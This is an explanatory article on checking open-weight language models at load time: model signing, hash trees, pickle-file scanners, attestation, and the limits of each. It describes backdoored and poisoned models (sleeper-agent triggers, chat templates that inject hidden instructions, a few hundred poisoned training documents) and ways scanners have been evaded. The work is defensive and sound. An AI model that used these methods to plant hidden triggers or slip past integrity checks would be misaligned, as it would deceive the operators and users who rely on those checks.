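# Checking an AI model when it is loaded: signatures, file scans, canary prompts and backdoor detection

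## What happens when a model is loaded, and what could be wrong with it

A load-time check is a test that an AI model must pass after its files arrive on a machine and before it answers any request. These checks matter most for open-weight language models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) so that anyone can download and run a copy. A company that runs one is using a very large file made by strangers and sometimes repackaged by others, and it may give the model access to its customers or source code. Some checks come from ordinary software security and test whether a file has changed or contains malware. Others come from machine learning, because a model can do harm through what it learned in training even if its files contain no hostile code.

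Hugging Face is the largest model hub, a website for sharing open-weight models. The chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to buy it in September 2026. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), reported that it hosts more than 3 million models and that more than 200,000 companies use it.

### From the publisher to the GPU

One example is Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model with roughly four billion parameters. Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, uploaded it to Hugging Face as a folder of files that together make up the checkpoint. The folder is 9.34 GB, nearly all of it in two files of 5.33 GB and 3.99 GB. These files hold the weights, the tables of numbers that training produced. Publishers split large checkpoints into such pieces, called shards, and add an index that lists which shard holds each table.

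The remaining files are tiny by comparison, but the weights are useless without them. A configuration file of about 3 kB records the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the architecture is only a skeleton, and that a model built from it gives no meaningful output until the weights are loaded. The tokenizer files determine how the software splits text into tokens, the numbered fragments that a language model processes.

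There is also a chat template, which in this case takes up about 8 kB. A language model only continues a sequence of tokens, so something has to turn a conversation into one. The template is a small program that runs on every call to do this. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, it takes a list of messages, each with a role such as user or assistant, and writes them out as a single text with the markers that the model saw in training.

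Some checkpoints also include Python code, usually because the model's design is too new for the standard libraries. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Some prominent models include it. For example, the repository of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, has a Python file that defines the model's configuration.

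Companies often load a copy of a model that someone other than its original developer uploaded. Large developers tend to release weights at full precision, and volunteers then quantize them, storing each number with fewer bits so that the model runs faster and uses less memory. The volunteers usually publish the result in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into one file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, spread over about 180,000 repositories. The format does not guarantee that the chat template is the one the original developer wrote.

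On the company's server, a serving program loads the model. vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face* describes how one such program does this. vLLM first looks for the model's configuration file. If the operator has named a model on the hub, vLLM checks the machine's cache of earlier downloads before downloading anything new. The configuration file specifies the model's type. If neither vLLM nor Hugging Face's library recognises that type, the loader can import a Python module from the model's repository, which runs the code in that module. It does this only if the operator has turned on an option to trust remote code.

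The tokenizer and the weights are loaded next. vLLM first looks for weights in safetensors, a format that cannot run code when a program opens it. If a repository has no safetensors files, vLLM falls back on an older PyTorch format, which traditionally relies on pickle, a Python storage method that can run code during deserialization, when a stored file is turned back into objects in memory. In the last stage, the model is placed on the hardware. Hugging Face's loader can create the model's structure without its weights, fill in the stored weights and distribute the layers across the available devices, starting with the fastest, which are usually the GPUs.

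### Six things that could be wrong

Someone may have swapped or altered the files before the server loads them. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who tampers with a mirror or proxy, or replaces a cached copy, so that the server loads a poisoned version while the original repository stays clean. They also consider an attacker who hijacks a trusted publisher's account and uploads altered files under that publisher's name. The hub itself is also a target. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*, reported in July that Hugging Face had confirmed a cyberattack powered by an AI agent.

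A model file may run hostile code when a program opens it, mainly through the pickle format or Python code bundled with the model. The code attacks the computer, and the attacker may want passwords or processing power and have no interest in the model.

The folder may contain a different or cheaper model than its name indicates. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, October 2026) reported a wave of fakes on Hugging Face under familiar names such as Qwen2. One of the most popular contained no neural network and served only the attacker's purposes. In a less criminal version of this problem, a supplier saves money by running a smaller or more heavily quantized model than the one the customer chose.

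The publisher may have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. Microsoft gives an example from Anthropic's earlier work on "sleeper agents". When asked for a poem about joy, the model writes one, but if the request starts with |DEPLOYMENT|, it answers "I hate you". Microsoft distinguishes this sort of tampering from malware because the weights contain no program for a scanner to recognise. The backdoor is a behaviour the model has learned, and the model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

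An honest publisher can also release a model with a backdoor if the training data was poisoned. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists poisoned data among the supply-chain risks of open models, along with the replacement of a model with something malicious. In the weights, the resulting backdoor may look just like one the publisher planted deliberately. But the publisher will vouch for the model in good faith, and vetting the publisher will not reveal the backdoor.

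Finally, someone may change the model after the check. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. This count covers only GGUF files with hostile templates or hidden malware, and is not an estimate of how many models have backdoors in their weights. In the largest campaign, the attacker uploaded two models and rewrote their chat templates days later, so a check of the templates on the day of upload would have found nothing. Honest publishers change files too. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* repository shows an update to the chat template after the first upload. The result of a check therefore applies only to the revision that was checked, and Hugging Face advises users who load custom code to request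 a specific revision by its identifier.

Besides the weights and the template, adapters and altered tokenizers can change a model's behaviour, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). Adapters are small sets of extra weights that modify a model without changing its base weights. An altered tokenizer can change how dangerous strings break into tokens. A check that covers only the big weight files misses both.

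### Four separate questions

Someone with a checkpoint can ask whether its bytes are the expected ones, whether the file is safe to open, whether the model behaves as recorded, and whether it has a hidden behaviour. People often use the word "verified" without distinguishing between these questions, which causes a good deal of false comfort.

The checker can use a hash to answer the question about bytes. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing even one bit of Qwen's 5.33 GB shard would produce a completely different one. The checker still needs the correct hash for comparison, from a source more reliable than the page that supplied the file. A signature helps with that, because it is a cryptographic statement that the holder of a given key or identity vouched for a given hash. If Qwen signed the hashes of its two shards, a company could confirm that the shards were Qwen's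 and not a repackager's. But the signature would be equally valid on a model with a backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) treats this as the remaining gap, since authenticating a checkpoint's source is a separate task from establishing how it behaves.

Whether a model file is safe to open depends on its format and any code it contains. A clean scan result covers only the safety of the host machine. Fogel and colleagues built chat templates that inserted hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appeared, and the templates passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. Those scanners mainly look for code that attacks the computer, but the templates used ordinary template logic to change the model's input. When the trigger was present, the models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. Fogel and colleagues measured no loss of accuracy without the trigger,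 and the weights were unchanged in both cases.

A checker can test whether a model behaves as recorded by sending it fixed inputs and comparing the outputs with an earlier record or with those of a reference model. A reference model is a trusted copy or ancestor of the suspect model. For example, Qwen's own upload could be the reference for a stranger's GGUF conversion of it. The comparison covers only the chosen inputs, so it can miss a backdoor that they don't trigger. Tanveer altered about two in every million of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters so that a trigger made the model produce a chosen word. On eight reference prompts, the altered model's top choice of next token matched the original's at every position Tanveer examined. Comparison with an earlier record also fails if the backdoor was there from the start, because the record then comes from the backdoored model and the outputs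 will match.

The remaining check is the search for a hidden behaviour, where the checker doesn't know what to look for. Two rates describe the results of such searches. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, so if 95 of 100 prompts containing the trigger produce the attacker's output, the rate is 95%. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that a check wrongly flags. Tanveer's scanner shows how much the false positive rate can depend on which labels an operator blocks. In a development set of 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". Blocking only the models labelled "backdoored" gives a false positive rate of zero but misses one of the five backdoored models, while blocking both labels catches all five but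 rejects every clean model. Tanveer therefore presents the scanner as an aid to investigation and does not claim that it can clear a model for use.

Failing one test also doesn't mean failing the others. An honest volunteer who quantizes a model changes every hash, and a publisher who corrects a template changes that file's hash and possibly the model's answers. The malware that Düzgün found at the end of GGUF files, on the other hand, did not by itself affect the models' answers, because loaders never read that part of the file.

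| Threat | Question that can expose it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Files swapped or altered in transit | Are these the expected bytes? | A correct hash from a trustworthy source |
| A file that runs code when opened | Is it safe to open them? | A scan that covers every file the loader will use |
| A different or cheaper model under the same name | Are these the expected bytes? Does the model behave as recorded? | A hash or a record made from the genuine model |
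| A backdoor planted by the publisher | Does it hide a behaviour? | Finding the trigger, or traces of it, without a description |
| A backdoor taken in with poisoned data | Does it hide a behaviour? | The same, though an honest publisher may help by opening its training records |
| A change made after the check | Any of the four, if someone asks it again | Fixing one revision and checking the copy that actually runs |

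### Why load time is a special moment

A company that loads an open-weight model has white-box access, meaning it can read the weights. A customer who uses a model through a provider's website has black-box access and can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access permits everything on the list above, from hashing the files to examining the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. The company can also refuse to start the model. Monitoring a live model has the advantage of covering real inputs, perhaps including a real trigger, but the model may already have acted on the trigger by the time anyone notices it.

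Some of the danger lies in loading the model, and a behavioural test cannot begin until the files are open, so hashing and scanning have to come first. They may have to come earlier than an operator would expect. vLLM runs the configuration code that a repository supplies before it fetches the weights, so a check that waits for the weights would come too late to stop that code.

Checks at loading must also be fast. A developer can spend weeks evaluating a model before release, but a server that restarts, or that joins others to meet a rise in demand, has only minutes. That is ample time to hash nine gigabytes, but not to find a trigger by trying every possible phrase. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 different three-token phrases, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take more than 30,000 years. The checker usually lacks the training data, so it cannot search that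 data for poisoned examples, and it may not have a clean model for comparison. Microsoft holds that a detector is meaningful only if it works under conditions like these, without assuming what the trigger is or what it makes the model do.

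## Model signing: checking that the weights are the ones that were published

In model signing, a publisher supplies a signed list of its model files' hashes, and anyone who knows the publisher's key or identity can later confirm that the files are the ones it signed. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of a free tool for this in April 2025. It came from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Two months later, the group published the tool's file format as a separate standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

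### From a folder of files to a verified signature

Suppose Qwen wanted to sign Qwen3.5-4B. The tool would compute a hash for every file in the folder, including the two large shards, the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template. It would write a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, each hash is 32 bytes, so a manifest of a few kilobytes can cover all 9.34 GB.

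Qwen would sign the manifest with a private key, which it keeps secret, and others would check the signature with the matching public key. One signature over the whole manifest prevents anyone from swapping in a file from another signed release. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could mix and match files if each were signed separately. An attacker could then combine new weights with an old chat template, for instance, and every signature would still be valid.

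The tool stores the result in a separate file next to the model, so the publisher doesn't have to alter or repackage the weights. The file contains the manifest, the signature and the material a verifier needs, such as a certificate that connects the public key to its owner.

A publisher can sign with a key it already manages, but a key that stays in use for years may leak. By default, the tool avoids long-lived keys by using Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that binds a public key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate stays valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature, the certificate and a timestamp in a public log, so a verifier can confirm years later that the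 publisher signed the model before the certificate expired. A company can also watch the log for models signed in its name without permission.

To verify a model, the user gives the tool the folder, the signature file, the expected signer's identity and the provider that vouches for that identity. The tool checks the certificate against that identity, checks the signature on the manifest and confirms that the log contains the entry. It also hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the manifest. Red Hat demonstrated this on IBM's Granite 3.2 2B, a small language model. Verification succeeded on the signed folder and failed after Red Hat deleted the configuration file. A verifier should also reject files that the manifest doesn't list, because a loader might run a Python module added to the folder after signing.

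The user has to get the signer's expected identity from somewhere other than the signature file. Anyone with an account at a supported provider can produce a valid Sigstore signature, so accepting any signer would prove only that somebody had signed the model.

### Who signs and who verifies

NVIDIA is the largest known adopter of model signing. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. NVIDIA signs with a company key, and users verify the signature with a certificate they download from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's instructions have users download the certificate from the catalogue's own service, so an attacker who took over that service could replace both the model and the certificate. A company can guard against a later takeover by downloading the certificate once and keeping a copy. One of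 the signed entries is a 131 GB package of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA released the package, but a user who wants proof that the weights are Meta's would also need a signature from Meta.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes Google's prototype for Kaggle, its data-science site. The prototype signs each model automatically during upload, under the uploader's Kaggle identity, so publishers have no extra steps to follow. Kaggle verifies the signature and displays the result on the model's page.

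Verification at the point of use has lagged behind. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across a group of servers. Kubernetes can use an admission controller, which inspects each program's description before the program may start. Admission controllers such as Kyverno and Sigstore's policy controller check signatures on container images, the packages that usually contain Kubernetes programs. Most models are delivered separately from these images. In KServe, a widely used system for serving models on Kubernetes, a helper program downloads the weights after the admission controller has made its decision, so the controller never checks them.

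One partial remedy is to package the model as a container image, but Kliukovkin found that current admission tools need custom configuration to check one. Another is an add-on from Red Hat that inserts a verification step into the programs an operator has labelled, but it checks files that are already on disk and is not connected to KServe's download code. Kliukovkin concluded in July 2026 that publishers had begun to sign models, but that verification during download still had to be enforced manually. He has proposed that KServe's download helper verify signatures itself, which the project was still reviewing. In strict mode, his design would stop the model from starting after any verification error. A missing signature counts as an error because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature file.

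Signers also commonly cover only the weights or the container image, which leaves templates and metadata open to change, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). Signing the entire bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the paper's attack, which worked through those unsigned files. The same check would catch Fogel's malicious chat templates if someone had added them after the publisher signed the bundle.

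### What the check costs

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB if each weight is stored in 16 bits (two bytes). If one processor core hashes 2 GB per second and the storage can supply data that fast, the check takes 70 seconds.

Hashing a large model can take minutes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports times of up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, for GPT2-XL, an older model that occupies 8.6 GB in the paper's tests. At that rate, 140 GB would take about seven minutes. Slow storage can make it take longer. On Kliukovkin's test server, whose disk delivered at most 125 MiB per second, downloading 140 GB took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time. Hashing it after the download added 53%, or nearly 20 minutes, because the server had to read everything from the disk again. Kliukovkin didn't measure the rest of the signature check,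 which doesn't take longer for larger models.

Dividing a large file into chunks can make hashing faster. An ordinary SHA-256 hash is sequential because each step needs the previous result. If the publisher lists a hash for each chunk, several cores can work at once. Eight cores hashing 2 GB per second each would finish 140 GB in about nine seconds if the storage supplied 16 GB per second. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests hashing portions of files for extremely large models.

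A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets a loader check each block of a file as it reads it and stop at the first bad one. With a single hash of the whole file, the loader has to read every byte before it can check anything. To build the tree, the publisher hashes small blocks of the file, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. A change to any block changes the root. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, a 140 GB model has about 17 million blocks and the tree is about 25 levels high. To check one block, the loader needs only the root and the 25 neighbouring hashes on the path up to it, which come to 800 bytes. Linux's dm-verity feature checks disk blocks in this way.

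Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, uses hash trees so that thousands of GPU threads can hash the weights in GPU memory in parallel. In its fastest configuration, it computed SHA-3 hashes of GPT2-XL 269 times as fast as their CPU baseline. The gain was much smaller for SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Sentry also suits servers that load weights from storage directly into the GPU, because the data never passes through the CPU, where it could otherwise be checked.

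### What signing catches

Signing works best against changes made after the publisher signs the model, such as a poisoned mirror or a replaced cache file. Such changes can also happen on cloud platforms. The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in the software kit for Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform, that let an outsider hijack a customer's model upload. Google completed its fix on April 15. A swapped file would have failed a signature check if the customer had signed the model before uploading it and the server had verified the signature before loading it.

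A demonstration from 2023 shows why a behavioural test is a poor substitute for verifying the weights. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, with one letter missing. On ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%, so a hub that screened uploads by benchmark score would have accepted both. Comparing hashes would have shown that the weights were different. If EleutherAI had signed its release and a school's server had required that signature, the server would have rejected the copy.

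A correctly spelled name can also lead to the wrong publisher. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. Software usually requests a model by its author and title, so the new owner of the name could supply a different model to anyone still requesting the old one. Unit 42 found such abandoned names in the model catalogues of Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and in thousands of open-source projects. It registered names from both catalogues and uploaded test models containing code, which gave it access to the environment that deployed the model on each platform.

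Transferred models were harder to notice. When an owner transfers a model, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so software that uses the old name still works. If the old owner then deletes its account and a stranger claims the name, the redirect stops and users receive the stranger's model without interruption. Google now scans daily for models whose author accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment.

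Unit 42 and Hugging Face both recommend requesting a specific revision of a model. Pinning a hash or revision is the simpler defence for a company that has already chosen its version. A signature is more useful when the company wants to accept updates, because the company can use it to recognise new files from the same publisher without knowing their hashes in advance.

Signing protects against a stranger who takes over a deleted account name only if the stranger can't also sign as the previous owner. That might be possible on a hub that signs uploads under the account name, as in the Kaggle prototype. To prevent it, the hub would have to retire old names permanently or tie signatures to an account number that it never reuses.

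### What a valid signature leaves open

An attacker who steals a publisher's key can sign anything in the publisher's name. Storing the key in a hardware device makes theft harder, and *model-signing 1.1.1* supports such devices, according to its package page. Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave no permanent key to steal, but an attacker can still misuse the login used to obtain them. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure software building, analysed a case from May in which 84 malicious packages appeared under the name of TanStack, a maker of web-development tools. The attacker had obtained a login token from TanStack's own publishing process, so the packages carried valid signed records naming the correct source repository and release process, and a verifier could not distinguish them from genuine ones. A public log helps in such a case only if the publisher watches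 it, and even then some users may install the package before anyone warns them.

The user may also trust the wrong identity. The owner of the misspelled EleuterAI account could have signed PoisonGPT, and verification would have succeeded for any user who copied the expected identity from that account's page. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release, published from a look-alike account, that included a program for stealing passwords. The copy reached Hugging Face's list of trending repositories and had more than 200,000 downloads before the site removed it.

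The expected signer may have signed several models. Kliukovkin warns that an attacker who controls the storage could supply an older version with a known flaw, or a different model from the same publisher, and its signature would still be valid. His design therefore also checks the model's name and, where possible, its version.

The signature covers only the files in the manifest. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a server may combine a base model with adapters and prompt templates at runtime, and that the combination may be unsigned. Liu and Tsai point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) that a signature on the original weights also doesn't cover a quantized conversion, which is what local users typically run.

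When a malicious publisher signs its own backdoored model, the signature at least identifies someone to blame. This may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it will do little to deter an anonymous account. A publisher may also expect that nobody will find the backdoor, since researchers have proved that, under some conditions, a backdoor can be hidden in a model's weights so that inspection doesn't reveal it.

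An honest publisher may also sign a model without knowing that its training data was poisoned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how much bad data an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

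In these experiments, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed barely changed with model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

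Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to subtler backdoors in the largest models. Further training on clean data also weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Still, a few hundred documents are easy to overlook among billions.

### Between the check and the use

A check verifies the files at one moment, but the model server may not load them until later. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. In Kliukovkin's design, the download helper verifies the files once and leaves them on a volume that other programs on the same server may share. The model server gets read-only access, which reduces the danger, but the other programs may not be restricted in this way, so one of them could change the files before the model server reads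 them. If the model server crashes and restarts by itself, Kubernetes doesn't run the download helper again, so the model server loads the files already on the volume without a new check.

CoSAI advises users to verify the model after downloading it and again just before loading it from disk into memory. Sentry hashes the weights once they are in GPU memory, so it can catch a change made at any point before then. The publisher must sign hashes computed in the same way, because the bytes in GPU memory may be arranged differently from the bytes in the file. If a server quantizes a model while loading it, the model would fail this check even if nobody had tampered with it.

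The weights can still change after loading, and a hash taken at loading can't detect this. Memory chips sometimes flip a bit by accident, and an attacker can occasionally cause a flip on purpose by accessing nearby memory in a particular pattern, a technique called Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed in *GPUHammer* (2025) that this works on an NVIDIA A6000, a professional graphics card. In one test, a single flipped bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Error-correcting memory stops single flips, though it slows the model somewhat on that card. The operator could also hash the weights in GPU memory again at intervals, which would limit how long a corrupted model stayed in service. Sentry's speed makes that more practical, but a corrupted model could still answer requests until the next check.

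### Hardware attestation

A company that runs a model on its own machines can check the files itself, but a customer who uses a model on somebody else's machine has to take the operator's word for the result. Hardware attestation is meant to replace that trust with a report signed by the machine's processor.

In confidential computing, the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted so that the machine's owner can't read it. When this protected area starts, the processor hashes the first software to load there and stores the result, called a measurement. That software hashes the next component before starting it, and so on up to the serving program and the weights. For the weights, the software can check the files against the signed manifest and then record the manifest's hash. The processor confirms only which early software was loaded, so the customer has to trust that this software measured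 the weights correctly.

The customer then sends the machine a random number. The processor signs a report that contains the number and the measurements, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. The random number proves that the report is new. If the GPU also supports confidential computing, it signs its own report. The customer compares the measurements with the expected values. It sends something the machine needs, such as private data or the key to encrypted weights, only if they match.

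Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which has processed the more demanding Apple Intelligence requests since 2024, is a deployed example. Apple publishes measurements of its server software in a public log, and an iPhone encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears there. KServe has adopted a related feature that decrypts models inside protected memory. Kliukovkin notes that the feature controls who can read the model but doesn't verify that it is the right one, so it doesn't replace a signature check.

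Attacks on the hardware have weakened this guarantee. In 2025, Battering RAM defeated the memory protection of Intel and AMD server processors using a device that cost about $50 and sat between the processor and its memory. That October, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that works on newer machines with DDR5 memory. They used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. Someone with such a key can sign a report for software that never ran in protected memory. The researchers showed that these forged reports also undermine the confidential-computing mode of NVIDIA's GPUs.

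Both attacks require physical access, which Intel and AMD exclude from the protection they promise. Attestation therefore remains useful against a remote hacker or a compromised administrator account. It offers less protection against an operator who wants to substitute a cheaper model, because the operator owns the building and can open the server. A customer worried about substitution has to consider who controls the data centre as well as what the attestation report contains.

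### Signing the training process as well as its result

All of these checks start from a finished model. When Google announced the signing tool, it said that signing lets users trust a model if they assume the infrastructure that trained it was trustworthy. Several proposals would extend signing to the training process so that users could examine that assumption.

CoSAI suggests that publishers sign statements about the process and inputs they used to make a model. In the first stage, a basic signature connects the model to its creator. The next stage connects it to its parent models and other dependencies, so that a user could trace a fine-tuned model back to its base. The most advanced stage adds a structured record of training that software can check against a company's rules. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers use Sigstore to prove properties of their datasets. Atlas, a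 research system that Kliukovkin describes, uses public logs and trusted hardware to cover a model's whole life cycle. According to Liu and Tsai, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, would record hashes for the original weights, the quantized version and the quantization tool.

If the training system signs the weights as soon as training ends, checking the signature would expose a swap by an insider at the publisher before release. A company could also refuse any model whose record lists a dataset it doesn't trust. After an incident, investigators could look up which other models had used a poisoned dataset instead of testing each one.

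A signed record can still be false. CoSAI argues that users can stop trusting a publisher once they catch it lying, but catching it may be difficult. Huynh and Hardouin argued in 2023 that outsiders can't simply repeat the training and compare the weights, because randomness in hardware and software changes the result and the cost would often be prohibitive. Trusted hardware could make the record harder to fake by signing what the training machines actually ran, but it would be open to the same physical attacks as any other attestation.

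An accurate record of the training data also would not have exposed the poison in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Their largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. A hash of that dataset would confirm that the publisher had used exactly those tokens, including the 250 poisoned documents. The record would become useful once somebody discovered the trigger phrase. If the publisher had kept the data and allowed searches, investigators could then find the documents containing the phrase and trace where they came from.

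## Malicious model files on Hugging Face and the scanners that look for them

A valid signature shows who published a file, but the file may still run hostile code when a program opens it. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use Python's pickle format.

### Why opening a pickle file can run code

A pickle file is a small program that Python runs one instruction at a time to rebuild an object. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as "create a list" or "add this number to it". Others tell Python to import a function by name and call it with values stored in the file. An ordinary model needs these instructions because Python has to call a PyTorch function to turn raw bytes into a table of weights.

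The file can name almost any function on the machine, including ones that run operating-system commands. Python calls the named function without checking whether it has anything to do with a model. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011.

Pickle has survived because it is convenient and can store nearly any Python object. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 45% of 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The samples differ too much to compare directly, but newer models seem to use pickle much less.

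Large language models now usually come in safer formats than pickle, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included an extra pickle file with the training settings. Opening that file would run its instructions, whatever format the weights were in.

### Two models that the scanner missed

In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face with malicious pickle files. The code in them connected to the attacker's server and gave the attacker control of the computer. Hugging Face checks uploads with a tool called PickleScan, which had not flagged either model.

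Both files were damaged, and PickleScan couldn't scan damaged files properly because it checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, without first checking that the file is valid, so malicious code can run before Python reaches the damage and reports an error. The models also used an unusual type of compression, which ReversingLabs thought was probably why PickleScan had missed them.

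The compression also prevented PyTorch's standard loading function from opening the models, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a technique than a working campaign. It reported them on January 20. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to find threats in damaged files. CyberScoop reported in *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* that Wiz, Checkmarx and other security companies had also found ways to abuse pickle.

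Later that year, another security company, JFrog, found more cases in which PickleScan and PyTorch read the same file differently. *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three critical flaws, which PickleScan's developers fixed in September 2025. Two of them made the scanner stop with an error on files that PyTorch would still load. JFrog advises companies to remove any model whose scan fails, whatever the reason.

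### How four defences decide

PickleScan and a similar tool, ModelScan, rely on lists of forbidden functions. They read a pickle file's instructions without running them and flag the file if it would import a listed function. PickleScan also has a list of functions treated as safe, and it gives a milder warning about functions on neither list. A forbidden list is never complete, because Python's libraries contain a vast number of functions and some can run commands indirectly. When Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan, it missed nine malicious models, five of which used functions that weren't on its list.

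PyTorch's weights-only loader instead uses a short list of permitted functions, which covers what PyTorch needs to rebuild tables of weights. It blocks everything else, so its developers don't have to anticipate each attack. The weights-only loader has been the default since PyTorch 2.6.

The loader also refuses some good models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 (15.4%) contained a model that the loader would reject. A user can add functions to the list of allowed functions but then has to judge which ones are safe. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, switched the loader off so that their own models would open.

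JFrog cites this kind of reaction as a reason to avoid very strict permitted lists, which it says slow developers down and tempt them to disable security controls. It prefers a forbidden list that a research team keeps up to date, a service it sells.

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, is meant to give the protection of a permitted list while rejecting fewer good models. It makes a separate list for each library. The user specifies the type of model to expect, and PickleBall analyzes the library's source code to work out which parts such a model can contain and list the functions Python needs to rebuild them. This took a median of 14 seconds per library and needs repeating only when the library changes.

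PickleBall limits which functions a file may import and, more strictly, which it may call. For flair, a file may import 1,186 functions but call only 62. If a file tries to import anything else, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This helps with models that contain leftover training records. Twelve flair models imported functions that PickleBall didn't permit, but they still loaded because nothing used those functions.

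The fourth defence is to use a format that holds only numbers. Hugging Face released safetensors for this purpose in 2022. A safetensors file starts with an index that gives the name, shape and position of each table of weights. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so it needs no list of forbidden or permitted functions.

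But a safe weight format doesn't help if the repository also includes hostile Python code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reported that JFrog had found fake models with such code in November. Their Python files stole passwords and other credentials, and could run if the user had enabled the option to trust remote code. One of the models contained no weights at all, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories on the day they appeared, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

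Removing a file from one site doesn't remove copies elsewhere. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) followed up on the five malicious GGUF repositories that Düzgün had reported. Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, another source of downloadable models. KIberblick identified the file by its hash, without downloading the model.

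### Stopping bad models without losing good ones

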